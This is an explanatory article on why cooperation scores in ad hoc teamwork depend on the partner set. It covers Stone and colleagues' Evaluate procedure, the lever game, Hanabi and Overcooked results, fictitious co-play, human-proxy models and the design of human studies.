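# Partner dependence in ad hoc teamwork and human-AI coordination evaluations

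## Why a cooperation score belongs to a pair of players

In ad hoc teamwork, an agent cooperates with partners it did not train with and could not make arrangements with beforehand. The term comes from artificial intelligence research, where an "agent" is any program or robot that observes a situation and acts in it. In 2010, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues posed the problem as a challenge to the field in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*. In their first example, a cyclist falls in a park abroad, and the few strangers who run to help have to work out, without a common language, who will call an ambulance and who knows first aid. They argued that robots and software would face the same problem once they stayed in service after their makers could no longer easily change them. For example, rescue robots from different countries might meet for the first time at the site of an earthquake.

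*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho et al., 2022) defines the problem by a few assumptions. The agent under test, called the ego agent, has not been able to train with its teammates or agree with them on roles or signals beforehand. It cannot reprogram its teammates, though its actions may influence theirs. Everyone on the team wants to complete the shared task, though some members may also have side goals that do not conflict with it.

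The related term "zero-shot coordination" loosely means cooperating with a new partner from the first game, without further training, so it overlaps heavily with ad hoc teamwork. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), who introduced the term in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used it more strictly, for cases where the partner's designer has also prepared it to play with strangers. Mirsky and colleagues classify zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all players receive the same reward. Recent work such as *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) also treats ad hoc teamwork as the broader problem, and as the natural next step after more progress on zero-shot coordination.

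### The team score has two inputs

It is reasonable to grade a player alone in chess, Go or two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. As *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) explains, an equilibrium strategy in such two-player games (one where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone) guarantees a minimum result against any opponent. Cooperative games offer no such guarantee, and how good a strategy is depends on what the teammates do.

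Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, illustrate this with two small decision trees. In the competitive one, the program plans for an opponent who will hold it to 3 points, but the human blunders and the program gets 7. In the cooperative one, the program heads for a branch worth 8, expecting the human to do their part, but the human blunders and the team gets 1, the worst result on the tree. A mistake that would help the program if the human were an opponent hurts both players when they are partners, and it hurts them more if the program had counted on perfect play.

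The team score therefore depends on both players, and J(ego, partner) denotes the average score the two would get over many games. When the two seats differ, evaluators usually have each agent play both seats and average the scores, as *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) does in its definitions.

In self-play, the ego agent's partner is a copy of itself. The term also refers to the standard training method, in which one learning program controls both players and improves them together. Cross-play pairs agents that trained separately, by the same method or by different ones. Wolski and colleagues run one training method several times, changing only the random seed, then pair player one from each run with player two from each run. They put the scores in a square table, with self-play scores on the diagonal and cross-play scores in the other cells. If the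 diagonal average is much higher than the average of the other cells, a good part of the agents' self-play score comes from having trained together.

Agents trained together have usually learned a convention, which is an arbitrary way of playing that works only if the partner follows it too. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of robots that must avoid running into each other. They succeed if both swerve left or both swerve right. Self-play training settles on one side by chance, so two robots from separate training runs will crash about half the time, even though neither crashes with a copy of itself.

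Papers mostly report a single number for each agent, and that number is an average. In the notation of *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for ad hoc teamwork research, it is the expected value of the team score over a distribution of test partners. Written out:

score(ego) = sum over all partners of [weight of partner × J(ego, partner)], with weights that add up to 1.

The partner set consists of the partners and their weights. Good practice is to fill it with held-out partners, which the ego agent did not meet in training. Most researchers weight every partner equally, but whoever assembles the pool still chooses how much each playing style counts. If eight of ten test partners play in one style and two in another, the first style gets 80% of the weight in the score.

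The best response to a partner is the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that gets the highest team score with that partner. Some partners are so weak that even the best response to them scores badly, so several benchmarks divide the team score by the best response's score. Partners can also have different best responses, in which case no ego agent is best with all of them unless it can recognise its partner and adjust.

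### The Evaluate procedure

Stone and colleagues built this dependence on partners into their test. Their procedure, Evaluate, compares two candidate agents, a0 and a1, on tasks from a domain D. In robot soccer, a task might be a match against a particular opponent. The procedure also requires a pool A of possible teammates and a score for how well a team does on a task.

1. Draw a task from D.
2. Draw a team of two or more agents at random from A, keeping only a team whose expected score on the task reaches a set minimum, s_min.
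3. Remove one member of the team at random.
4. Put a0 in the empty place, play the task, and add the score to a0's total.
5. Put a1 in the same place instead, play the task, and add the score to a1's total.
6. Repeat all this many times and compare the totals.

If a0 ends up ahead, the conclusion is that a0 is the better ad hoc team player in domain D "over the set of possible teammates A". This does not show how well a0 cooperates in general. A different set of teammates may lead to a different conclusion without contradicting the first.

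Both candidates join the same broken-up teams, so they also meet the same partners equally often. Fewer comparisons meet this condition than one might expect. When a paper compares two agents by their self-play scores, each agent's only partner is itself, so the scores come from different partner sets. Scores from cross-play within a method also come from different partner sets, because agents made by method X play only with other agents made by X.

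The minimum score s_min excludes incompetent teammates. Stone and colleagues call an agent in the pool competent if it belongs to at least one team from the pool whose expected score reaches s_min on every task in the domain. Step 2 then requires the team drawn to meet the same minimum. If the score collapses after the swap, the remaining teammates' inability to do the task cannot be the cause, because their team met the minimum before one of them was replaced.

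Competence in this sense depends on the pool. An excellent player counts as incompetent if its natural partners are missing from A. The level of the bar is also a judgement call. A high bar admits only teams that already work very well together, along with whatever private habits make them work. Later researchers often use a simpler filter. Wolski and colleagues, for instance, trained agents from 22 implementations of one method and, before looking at any cross-play, discarded the eleven whose average self-play score was below 5 points.

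Stone and colleagues left open how wide A should be. They described widening it as a way to make the challenge harder step by step, and expected early work to keep it narrow. The candidates may know A in advance, even if it is infinite and defined only by limits, such as a maximum teammate speed of two metres a second. They do not know which of its members they are about to meet.

### Overcooked and Hanabi

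Most of the evidence on how much the partner matters comes from two games. Carroll and colleagues built the first, a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook for 20 timesteps, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup delivered earns the team 20 points. At each timestep, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it. In the original experiments, a game lasts 400 timesteps.

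The standard kitchen maps, called layouts, test different things:

- Cramped Room is so small that the cooks keep getting in each other's way.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a better position for some of the jobs, so the team does best if each takes the work that suits its side.
- Coordination Ring makes the cooks manage their trips between opposite corners of the room.
- Forced Coordination separates them so that neither can serve a soup alone.
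- Counter Circuit rewards a trick that is not obvious, which is to pass onions across the counter instead of carrying them round it.

Hanabi is a card game for two to five players who all belong to one team. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, with ranks from 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one stack per colour in rising order. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in one teammate's hand. It uses up one of eight information tokens, and a discard wins a token back. Playing a card that does not fit costs one of three lives. Each card on a stack is worth a point, up to 25, but under the published rules a team that loses all three lives scores zero. (Many researchers let such a team keep its points. Bard and colleagues found that the choice matters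 considerably when strangers play together, because strangers misread each other.)

Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to state the colour and rank of all 25 cards it needs. Good players therefore give hints extra meaning. A player who points at a single red card early in the game tells its owner that the card is red and implies that it is worth playing now. A newcomer can work out some of these implications on the spot, but others are pure convention.

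For tests with unfamiliar partners, Bard and colleagues recommended using a held-out pool of varied agents. They also recommended that the ego agent see ten games its future teammates played among themselves, play one game with them, and have its memory wiped before the next trial. In games for three or more players, copies of one partner fill all the other seats. Otherwise, two members of the pool might coordinate badly with each other and lower the score through no fault of the ego agent.

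### The lever game

Neither of these games is simple enough to calculate by hand, but Hu and colleagues used a much smaller one that is. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking. If they choose the same lever, they receive its reward; otherwise they get nothing. Suppose first that every lever has a reward of 1.0 and nothing distinguishes one from another. The strangers can only guess, so they match one time in ten, for an average reward of 0.1.

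If one lever's reward drops to 0.9 while the other nine stay at 1.0, that lever gives the smallest reward but is the only one both players can single out.

An agent that trains by self-play will end up on one of the nine levers worth 1.0, since it controls both players and has no reason to accept less. Which of the nine it lands on is an accident of training. Call it a 1.0 agent. A 0.9 agent always pulls the odd lever. (Other-play, the training method that Hu and colleagues proposed, leads to this choice, on the argument that a partner with no shared labels for the levers should reason its way to the same place.) The team scores look like this:

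| Ego agent | With its own copy | With an independently trained 1.0 agent | With a 0.9 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 agent | 1.0 | 0.11 on average | 0 |
| 0.9 agent | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

The average score of 0.11 reflects the one-in-nine chance that two separately trained agents, each scoring 1.0 in self-play, settled on the same lever. Any particular pair scores either 1.0 or 0.

Which agent cooperates better depends on the partners. When each agent plays with copies of itself, the 1.0 agent scores higher. When each plays with independently trained agents of its own kind, the 0.9 agent leads by 0.9 to 0.11. For a mixed partner set, let p be the share of 0.9 agents, and let the rest be 1.0 agents spread evenly over the nine levers. The 0.9 agent then scores 0.9p and the 1.0 agent scores (1 − p)/9. The two are level when 8.1p = 1 − p, which gives p = 1/9.1, or about 11%. With 5% of 0.9 agents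 in the set, the 1.0 agent leads by 0.106 to 0.045. With 20%, it trails by 0.089 to 0.18. Both agents are the same in the two tests, so the ranking reverses only because the mix of partners changes.

The crossing point also depends on which 1.0 agents are in the set. If they are all exact copies of the 1.0 agent under test, that agent scores 1 − p, and the 0.9 agent overtakes it only when p exceeds about 53%.

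The Evaluate procedure's result also depends on the pool of partners and on s_min. If a pool has twenty agents (two 1.0 agents on each of the nine levers, plus two 0.9 agents) and s_min is 0.5, only the ten matching pairs qualify, and one of those consists of 0.9 agents. A 1.0 candidate then averages 0.10 a round and a 0.9 candidate averages 0.09. Adding a third 0.9 agent raises the number of matching pairs to twelve, three of which consist of 0.9 agents. The 1.0 candidate now averages 0.083 and the 0.9 candidate averages 0.225, which reverses their ranking. If the original pool is kept but s_min is raised to 0.95, no pair of 0.9 agents qualifies, and the 0.9 candidate can never score.

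Whether the 0.9 lever is the right choice depends on the partner. Treutlein and colleagues point out that an agent trained as the best response to a population of self-play agents would spread its choices over the levers worth 1.0, while players who have all prepared for strangers do best by choosing the lever worth 0.9.

Current language models face much the same problem. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests them on a game called Cat and Dog. One player, Alice, sees which animal is present, and the other, Bob, has to guess it. A correct guess scores 10 points and a wrong one minus 10. Alice can signal by switching a light on or leaving it off, which uses no points, or she can spend 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Either player can also quit for a small reward. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for cat, so it did well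 when paired with itself. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated "on" as the natural signal for dog. If Bob always trusts the light, signalling earns an average of 20q − 10 points, where q is the share of partners who read it Alice's way. It therefore beats the safe 5 points from removing the wall only if more than three quarters of partners do. Greater capability did not reliably help, since the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

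Removing the wall works with any Bob who can see the animal and wants the points, whereas the 0.9 lever needs a partner who had the same idea. How much the partner matters therefore varies between games, and between ways of playing the same game.

In Hanabi, an agent's score depends heavily on its partner. Bard and colleagues took ten agents from independent runs of one learning method, added one from another method, and had them play two-player games in every combination. The agents scored 20 or more with copies of themselves, but their scores dropped sharply when they played with each other, in some cases to almost zero. Part of that drop must come from the rule that a team scores zero if it loses three lives. The agents' conventions were plainly incompatible. One agent from the first method used colour hints to mark a teammate's fourth card as safe to discard, while another used the choice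 of colour to show which card to play.

Hu and colleagues later trained four variants of a different method, with twelve agents for each. The four variants had nearly equal average scores in self-play, from 23.93 to 24.09 points. In cross-play with other agents of the same variant, the averages ranged from 2.52 to 22.07.

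## How Overcooked scores change when the partner changes

Strangers lose a large part of the score in Overcooked, even though they should have an easier time than in Hanabi because there are no hidden cards or hints to misread, and in the original version both cooks can see the whole kitchen. Two studies established this, and much of the later work on Overcooked uses their methods or data. Carroll and colleagues tested agents by pairing them first with a model of human play and then with people. Two years later, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) tried to train an agent to play with people without using any human play.

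### Two clones of human players

Testing every agent with people is slow and expensive, so Carroll and colleagues built a human proxy, a model of human play that replaces a person as the test partner. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and recorded pairs of them playing each layout for about 1,200 timesteps. They discarded games that ended early or in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could earn alone (220 points in Cramped Room, 150 in Coordination Ring). That left 15 to 17 games for most layouts, but only 12 for Forced Coordination.

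They then divided each layout's games at random into two groups and trained one model on each group by behaviour cloning. Each model learns to predict the recorded player's next action from a description of the kitchen. Because there were so few games, this description consisted of 64 hand-picked features, such as the relative position of the nearest onion, instead of the full map.

Of the two models, BC served as a training partner and H_proxy served only as the test partner. An agent trained with BC is therefore tested with a held-out partner, but one similar to BC, since both are clones made with the same method from the same pool of players. Carroll and colleagues accepted that BC was probably closer to H_proxy than to a real person.

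Some of the proxy's behaviour came from the researchers and not from the data. The clones sometimes repeated one action for ever, for instance by walking into each other, so a rule made them act at random after three timesteps in the same position. The researchers also trained five versions of each clone and picked one by hand, choosing an H_proxy that scored slightly higher than BC, because they expected a real person to outplay a copy. On the first three layouts most clones, paired with themselves, scored about as well as an average human. On Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit they did much worse. (Later researchers have criticised such proxies on several grounds, one being that 58% of the recorded human actions are "do nothing", as *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) reports.)

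*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still uses the recordings. It trains its test clones on 30% of them, or five games per layout, except Forced Coordination, which has three.

### Scores with the human proxy

Carroll and colleagues compared several kinds of ego agent, training a separate one for each layout:

- The self-play agent learned with copies of itself.
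- The population-trained agent came from a group of three that learned by playing each other, with the worst regularly replaced by an altered copy of the best.
- The clone-trained agent learned with BC as its partner. On most layouts it began in self-play and moved over to BC gradually, because agents that met a competent clone from the start tended to let it do all the work.
- BC itself also took a turn as ego agent, to show what plain imitation achieves.

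They added a "gold standard", an agent trained with H_proxy itself. Its score estimates what the best response to the proxy would get.

The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well when paired with agents like themselves. With H_proxy, they struggled to match even BC, which was trained only to imitate people. The agent trained with a behavior clone as its partner scored higher than both and came closer to the gold standard.

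A drop like this has two possible sources, and the gold standard helps to separate them. Write SP for the self-play agent, H for the proxy and G for the gold standard:

J(SP, SP) − J(SP, H) = [J(SP, SP) − J(G, H)] + [J(G, H) − J(SP, H)]

The first bracket is mostly due to the weaker partner. The proxy plays less well than a trained agent, and even an agent that had practised with it could not fully make up for that. The second bracket is the score that the self-play agent could have earned with the same partner but did not. Carroll and colleagues found a substantial loss of this second kind, so human weakness cannot explain the whole drop. However, the accuracy of this split depends on how well the agents were trained. In one seat of Asymmetric Advantages, a team that included the proxy outscored a pair of self-play agents, so self-play had not found the best way to play that kitchen.

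The agents' behavior during the games may explain what went wrong. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot, so they stood waiting for a soup there while their partner filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, they usually moved in only one direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, for each part of the task and collided with anyone coming the other way. The clone-trained agent used both pots, and when it carried onions it tended to take whichever route its partner left free.

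Carroll and colleagues also tested planners, which search ahead for good moves instead of learning from practice, but the computation was feasible on only two layouts. A planner built to expect a partner following the best joint plan scored higher with a copy of itself than the learned agents did with theirs. With H_proxy, it fell far below the gold standard, largely because its plans required a partner who moved at full speed. A planner with an exact model of H_proxy did well. But when the planner's model was BC, a clone made in the same way as H_proxy, the pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing. The researchers had removed all randomness from the players to keep the search manageable, so nothing could break the loop.

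### Sixty people

For the user study, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people on Mechanical Turk and paired each with one type of agent: self-play, population-trained or clone-trained. Everyone played all five layouts in the same order.

The clone-trained agent scored highest on three layouts and about matched the better of the other two agents on the remaining two. On some layouts, it scored significantly higher with people than pairs of people did. An analysis of variance found a significant difference between the agent types (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). In pairwise tests, the clone-trained agent beat both the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01). The order from the simulations held, but the clone-trained agent's advantage was smaller.

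The result also depends somewhat on which partners are counted. The researchers removed 41 games, some because they were broken and others because the person was not trying to cook. Many participants, told that their partner was an AI, had apparently set out to test it, for example by getting in its way. With the uncooperative games included, the F value falls to 4.10, and the advantage over the self-play agent just misses significance (p = .06). The paper again reports p below .01 for the overall test, but an F of 4.10 with 2 and 250 degrees of freedom gives a p of about .018. Excluding these games makes sense if all partners want the soup delivered, as ad hoc teamwork assumes, but a robot sold to the public would meet some uncooperative people.

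The evidence for any single layout is weak. A NeurIPS reviewer of Carroll and colleagues pointed out that the error bars separated on only two layouts. Another reviewer suspected that the fixed order of layouts in the recorded human games had caused learning effects, and the user study kept that order. Every group had the same amount of practice, so it cannot have favoured one agent over another, but it does make layouts harder to compare.

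Carroll and colleagues guessed that the effect was weaker with people because people adapt to the agent, which the proxy cannot do. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play agent always carried its soup to the counter by the same route, even when someone was standing in the way. A person can notice this and step aside. Such learning would help the self-play agent most, because its habits are the hardest to work with.

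The guess is plausible, and the researchers did see people making adjustments of this kind. But they did not measure whether scores rose in the course of a game, and at least two other things could have narrowed the gap. The clone-trained agent had practised with a near relative of H_proxy, so the simulation was a friendlier test for it than a game with a person. The agents were not quite the same, either: after the user study the researchers improved their training settings and reran the simulations, but not the study. (A rival account of the whole result is that an erratic training partner simply takes an agent into a wider range of situations, which *OvercookedV2* (2025) later examined by training agents on the same layouts with and without added variety in the game states.)

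### Fictitious co-play

The clone-trained agent needs recordings of people. Strouse and colleagues, at DeepMind, wanted to do without them, and argued that what an agent needs is a varied set of training partners. Their method, fictitious co-play, makes the variety artificially:

1. Train 32 agents separately in self-play, changing nothing but the random seed.
2. Keep three saved copies, or checkpoints, of each agent: one from before training, one from the point where it earned half its final score, and one from the end. This makes 96 partners.
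3. Freeze all 96, then train a new agent with partners drawn at random from the pool.

Partners trained from different seeds follow different conventions, such as which way round to walk, and the checkpoints range in skill from a cook who wanders at random to an expert. The partners are frozen, so only the new agent can adjust, using its memory of what its partner has done so far in the game.

Strouse and colleagues compared it with a self-play agent, with agents from a population of 32 that learned by playing each other, and with their own version of the clone-trained agent. They had only five human games per layout for their clones, again divided between a training partner and a human proxy. All the agents then played with three sets of held-out partners:

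- the human proxy, a single model;
- 60 varied self-play agents, made from five new seeds, four network designs and the same three stages of training;
- five agents with no training at all, which behave more or less at random.

The fictitious co-play agent scored highest with every set of partners on every layout. It beat the clone-trained agent even when the partner was the human proxy, although only the clone-trained agent had trained with a model that imitates human play.

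To find out which kind of variety mattered, Strouse and colleagues retrained the agent with only the 32 finished partners, and then with finished partners of four different network designs. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per game.

| Partner set | Full method | No past checkpoints | No past checkpoints, varied designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
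| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The three versions of the method ranked in the same order with all three partner sets, but the size of the benefit varied widely. Adding past checkpoints multiplied the score by 1.6 with the varied self-play agents, 2.3 with the human proxy and 8.6 with the untrained agents. Adding varied network designs as well made almost no difference.

In another of their experiments, training with a few partners of mixed skill worked better than training with many experts, each with its own habits. With a pool of only four self-play agents, or twelve partners counting their less skilled checkpoints, fictitious co-play made 8.4 deliveries with the human proxy. Training with 32 expert partners and no checkpoints had led to only 4.7.

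Two of the three test sets, the varied self-play agents and the untrained agents, favour the method because the same procedure produced its training partners. These test agents differ from the training partners only in their seeds and, in some cases, their network designs. Strouse and colleagues were not very surprised that an agent copes with untrained partners after practising with similar ones. They were more struck by how badly the other agents did.

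These two sets are not independent evidence, because the five untrained agents are also in the group of 60. That group includes 20 untrained agents in total. If all 20 behave like those five, then with the other 40 partners the full method would average about 12.5 deliveries, and the version without past checkpoints about 9.9. The benefit of the checkpoints would then shrink from 62% to about 27%, and untrained partners would account for roughly three fifths of the original gap.

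The human proxy is therefore the only test partner from a different source, and it is a single model trained on a few games. Strouse and colleagues also used it during design, choosing a pool of 32 self-play agents after comparing how pools of different sizes scored with it. The choice cannot have mattered much, since pools of 64 and 128 scored 10.4 and 10.8.

### A study with 114 people

Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 participants through Prolific, an online service for finding research volunteers, and paid them a basic fee plus ten cents for each soup. Each person played 20 one-minute games with agents in shuffled order, and after every second game said which of the last two partners they preferred. Because the same people played with every type of agent, differences in their skill largely cancel out. In the earlier study, each person played with only one type of agent, so a group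 that happened to have better players could have skewed the result.

People delivered more soups when teamed with the fictitious co-play agent than with any other agent. The t-values, which divide each difference by its standard error, were 7.8 against the clone-trained agent, 8.2 against the population-trained agents and 12.3 against the self-play agent (all p < .001). The clone-trained agent beat the self-play agent, as it had in Carroll and colleagues' study. With people too, the full method beat the version without past checkpoints by a wide margin (t = 14.4).

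The participants also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to each of the others, but less decisively. Their preference for it over the clone-trained agent was only just significant (p = .047), and on Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination they sometimes preferred a different partner. They liked the clone-trained agent better than the population-trained ones (p = .003), a preference that team scores would miss because the two kinds of agent did not differ significantly in soups delivered.

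The agents' recorded moves fit the earlier explanation of why self-play agents are awkward partners. On layouts with two pots, the fictitious co-play agent used both almost equally, much as people do, while the other agents strongly favoured one. It also spent more of the game moving than the other agents did, about 35% of the time, on every layout except Forced Coordination. Strouse and colleagues read this as a sign that it got stuck behind people less often.

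### Comparing scores between partners and between studies

The 10.6 deliveries with the human proxy cannot be compared directly with the deliveries with people, because games with agents lasted 540 timesteps and games with people lasted 300. Dividing by game length does not fully correct for this, because every game starts with empty pots and a shorter game spends a larger share of its time on the first soup. The scores therefore cannot be used to measure how much harder or easier people are to work with than the proxy. With both kinds of partner, however, fictitious co-play came first, and the clone-trained agent was ahead of the self-play agent.

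Comparing the two studies with each other is even harder because Strouse and colleagues rebuilt the game from its published description, used a different learning algorithm and trained one agent for all five kitchens. Their population-trained agents did significantly better than self-play, whereas those in the earlier study had much the same trouble as the self-play agent. Strouse and colleagues suspected that the earlier population, with only three members, was too small to stay varied. The game has also changed over the years. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* points out that a newer version of the original code lets a cook start a pot with ingredients missing, which produces a worthless soup and makes the task much harder to learn.

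The advantage of fictitious co-play may also depend on a large amount of training. Ordonez (2022) rebuilt the method on one consumer graphics card for a bachelor's thesis at Delft, *Fictional Co-Play for Human-Agent Collaboration*, using eight self-play agents and about 25 million training steps, whereas the original used a billion steps for each agent. On Cramped Room, with the proxy from the 2019 study, the rebuilt version scored only slightly higher than the self-play and population-trained agents and lower than the clone-trained one, which reverses the order of the two leading methods. The test was small, with three seeds and large differences between them.

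More recent figures show how much the effect of changing partners depends on the kitchen. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports scores over ten seeds for independent PPO, a standard learning method used here in self-play, and for fictitious co-play. In the table, a "stranger" is an agent from a separate training run of the same method.

| Layout | Self-play agent with its copy | Self-play agent with a stranger | Fictitious co-play agent with its copy | Fictitious co-play agent with a stranger |
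|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 | 224 | 227 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 159 | 166 |
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 103 | 107 |

The self-play agents lose about a quarter of their score in Cramped Room and 86% of it in Coordination Ring, where two cooks who walk in opposite directions block each other. They lead in all three kitchens when paired with their own copies but trail in all three when paired with strangers. The strangers must be partly responsible for that reversal, because a self-play agent played with another self-play agent that had different fixed habits, while a fictitious co-play agent played with a partner that had also trained to adapt to others.

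## The case for testing with people or with models of people

If a change of partner can reverse a ranking, evaluators have to decide which partners to use. One answer is that an agent meant for people should be judged by how well it scores with people. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) formalise this goal as maximising the average of J(agent, human) over P_H, the distribution of ways real people play. P_H is unknown, so researchers can either sample it by recruiting players or replace it with a model, as Carroll and colleagues did with their human proxy. Both approaches estimate the same average, but their supporters disagree about which estimate to trust.

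### What people add to a test

The main argument for recruiting human players is that people adapt to their partner, and nobody has a reliable model of how. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) wrote human-like test partners by hand for a small game in which two players try to land on the same space of a five-space line. They judged this infeasible for Overcooked and recruited people instead.

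A person may also change plan halfway through a game. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents an agent designed for such partners and reports an online test with 119 people. The agent estimates its partner's type. At each step, it checks how well each type would have predicted the partner's last move, and it revises the estimate when the predictions are wrong. Tests with a partner that follows only one plan cannot show whether revising the estimate during a game helps.

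People also differ from one another. Sarkar and colleagues trained eight agents in sequence, rewarding each new one for playing well with itself and badly with the earlier ones, so that they would settle on different conventions. They then trained a single agent, CoMeDi, on all eight and tested it with 25 people. Afterwards they used a classifier to match the situations in those games to the eight conventions. In Coordination Ring, 20 people mostly followed the same convention, three followed a second and two followed a third, and nobody kept to one convention throughout. In Cramped Room the split was 16, eight and one. (Some players may have been following the agent's lead, so they might have played differently with someone else.)

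A small study can miss the rarer styles. If 12% of people play a certain way, as three of the 25 did in Coordination Ring, a random group of twelve will include none of them about 22% of the time.

Finally, people can say which partners they prefer, and their answers do not always match the scores. Yu and colleagues designed a kitchen, Distant Tomato, where cooks can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes. Both soups earn 20 points. Tomato soup cooks faster, but the tomatoes are so far away that onion soup is the better choice. A soup that mixes the two earns nothing, so the cooks have to agree. Their agent, trained with their method, hidden-utility self-play (HSP), added tomatoes to a pot its partner had started with tomatoes. The three baseline agents, one of them trained by fictitious co-play, never did this and often added onions instead.

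Twelve people played in this kitchen. They first played freely with all four agents and ranked them by how helpful they were, then played 24 games in which they were told to score as high as they could. The players generally agreed that the HSP agent was the best partner. Yet in the scored games its teams averaged about 319 points, the lowest of the four, while the fictitious co-play agent's teams averaged about 336. With so few players and standard deviations of roughly 60 to 80 points, that order could be due to chance, but the scores do not show the advantage that the players felt.

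The likely reason is that people who want points go over to onions, which every agent can handle. Yu and colleagues warn that a player told to score may simply adapt to the agent, and they treat human feedback as the fundamental measure. (Their agent was not just pleasant company. It scored clearly more than its rivals in two of the five kitchens they used.)

Scores can also rise without people's opinions of the agent improving. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained an agent by searching for simulated partners with which it did badly. In a kitchen with two ingredients, teams of one person and this agent scored 38% more than teams of one person and the best earlier agent, but the players found it about as frustrating as the other agents.

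Players' comments can also explain a fault that a score only detects. One player in Sarkar and colleagues' study wrote that they and the CoMeDi agent would get into a flow, but that the agent would then break it. CoMeDi has no memory of earlier moves, so it can abandon a convention it has just established with its partner.

### Which people

"People" can mean many different partner sets. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, recruited 148 students at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and kept 130, after dropping those who left the questionnaire incomplete or gave zeros for everything. Seventy of the 130 had never played Overcooked, and seven considered themselves experts. The other studies recruited and paired people differently:

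| Study | Players | Games with agents, per person | Agents each person met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 60 volunteers, over 90% of them new to Overcooked | Free play, then 24 games in one kitchen | All four |
| Li and colleagues | 130 students | Ten, two in each of five kitchens | The new agent and one of four rivals |
| Sarkar and colleagues | 25 paid Prolific users of varying experience | 16, eight in each of two kitchens | All four |
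| Chaudhary and colleagues | 40 Prolific users | Six | Six, one per game |

Which agents each participant plays with determines which comparisons are reliable. In the study by Li and colleagues, every participant played with the new agent, but only about 32 would have played with any particular rival. The new agent's lead over a rival is therefore measured on people who played with both, but comparing two rivals means comparing results from different people, who may differ in skill.

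Instructions and pay also affect the partner set. Li and colleagues paid players 50 yuan, plus 5 yuan for each kitchen in which they reached a target score. Sarkar and colleagues warned that they might reject anyone who consistently failed to score. Both rules encourage people to play for points and put up with the agent's habits. Yu and colleagues first encouraged people to explore and only later asked for points, so the same twelve people in Distant Tomato amounted to two partner sets. They also made their agents wait seven steps before each move, because players in earlier trials were uncomfortable with a much faster partner and could contribute little.

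The choice of people matters most when a paper compares an agent with human performance. In Coordination Ring, CoMeDi and its human partners averaged 3.68 soups a game, against 3.25 for people who played with an expert human (p = .045). Sarkar and colleagues conclude that their agent surpassed human-level performance. But the human score comes from one expert, trained to adapt to different styles, who played in person with eight people from outside the group of 25. Those eight had already played with all the agents. The two conditions therefore differ in the partners, their practice and the setting as well as the ego agent, and another expert might have scored differently.

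### Cost and repeatability

Human studies in Overcooked are fairly inexpensive. Sarkar and colleagues paid each person $10.33 for about 40 minutes. The total was $258 for 400 games with agents, or about 65 cents a game, before any platform fees.

People cannot play thousands of games on demand while an agent is still in training. Chaudhary and colleagues tracked their agents' progress during training with a model cloned from human play. Doing the same with people would have meant recruiting a new group for every measurement. Researchers also cannot repeat a human study exactly, because the next group will differ from the last, and people who have already played with the agents are no longer new partners.

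The samples are also often small. Yu and colleagues measure the preference for agent A over agent B as (N_A − N_B)/N, where N_A people rank A higher, N_B people rank B higher, and N is the total number of participants in that kitchen. With twelve participants, one person switching their preference from A to B changes the result by 1/6.

Statistical tests can hide this uncertainty. Chaudhary and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸⁰ for one comparison, although each agent could have played at most 40 games with people. An ordinary t-test on 40 games per agent would need a t-value well above 1,000 to produce that p-value. The calculation probably treated many observations from the same game as independent, which makes a difference look far more certain than it is.

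### Models of practised Hanabi players

A good human proxy would avoid these problems because it is cheap and the same for everyone. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built a public test for Hanabi around such proxies. They had far more data than the Overcooked researchers: 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, a site where people play online.

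All the games follow the H-group conventions, a written collection of strategies that players on the site learn and combine. Dizdarević and colleagues stress that styles can still differ, because players mix the techniques according to their strength. But the players are all practised members of one community, averaging 23.09 points out of 25 in two-player games, and the partner set does not include people who learned Hanabi casually at home.

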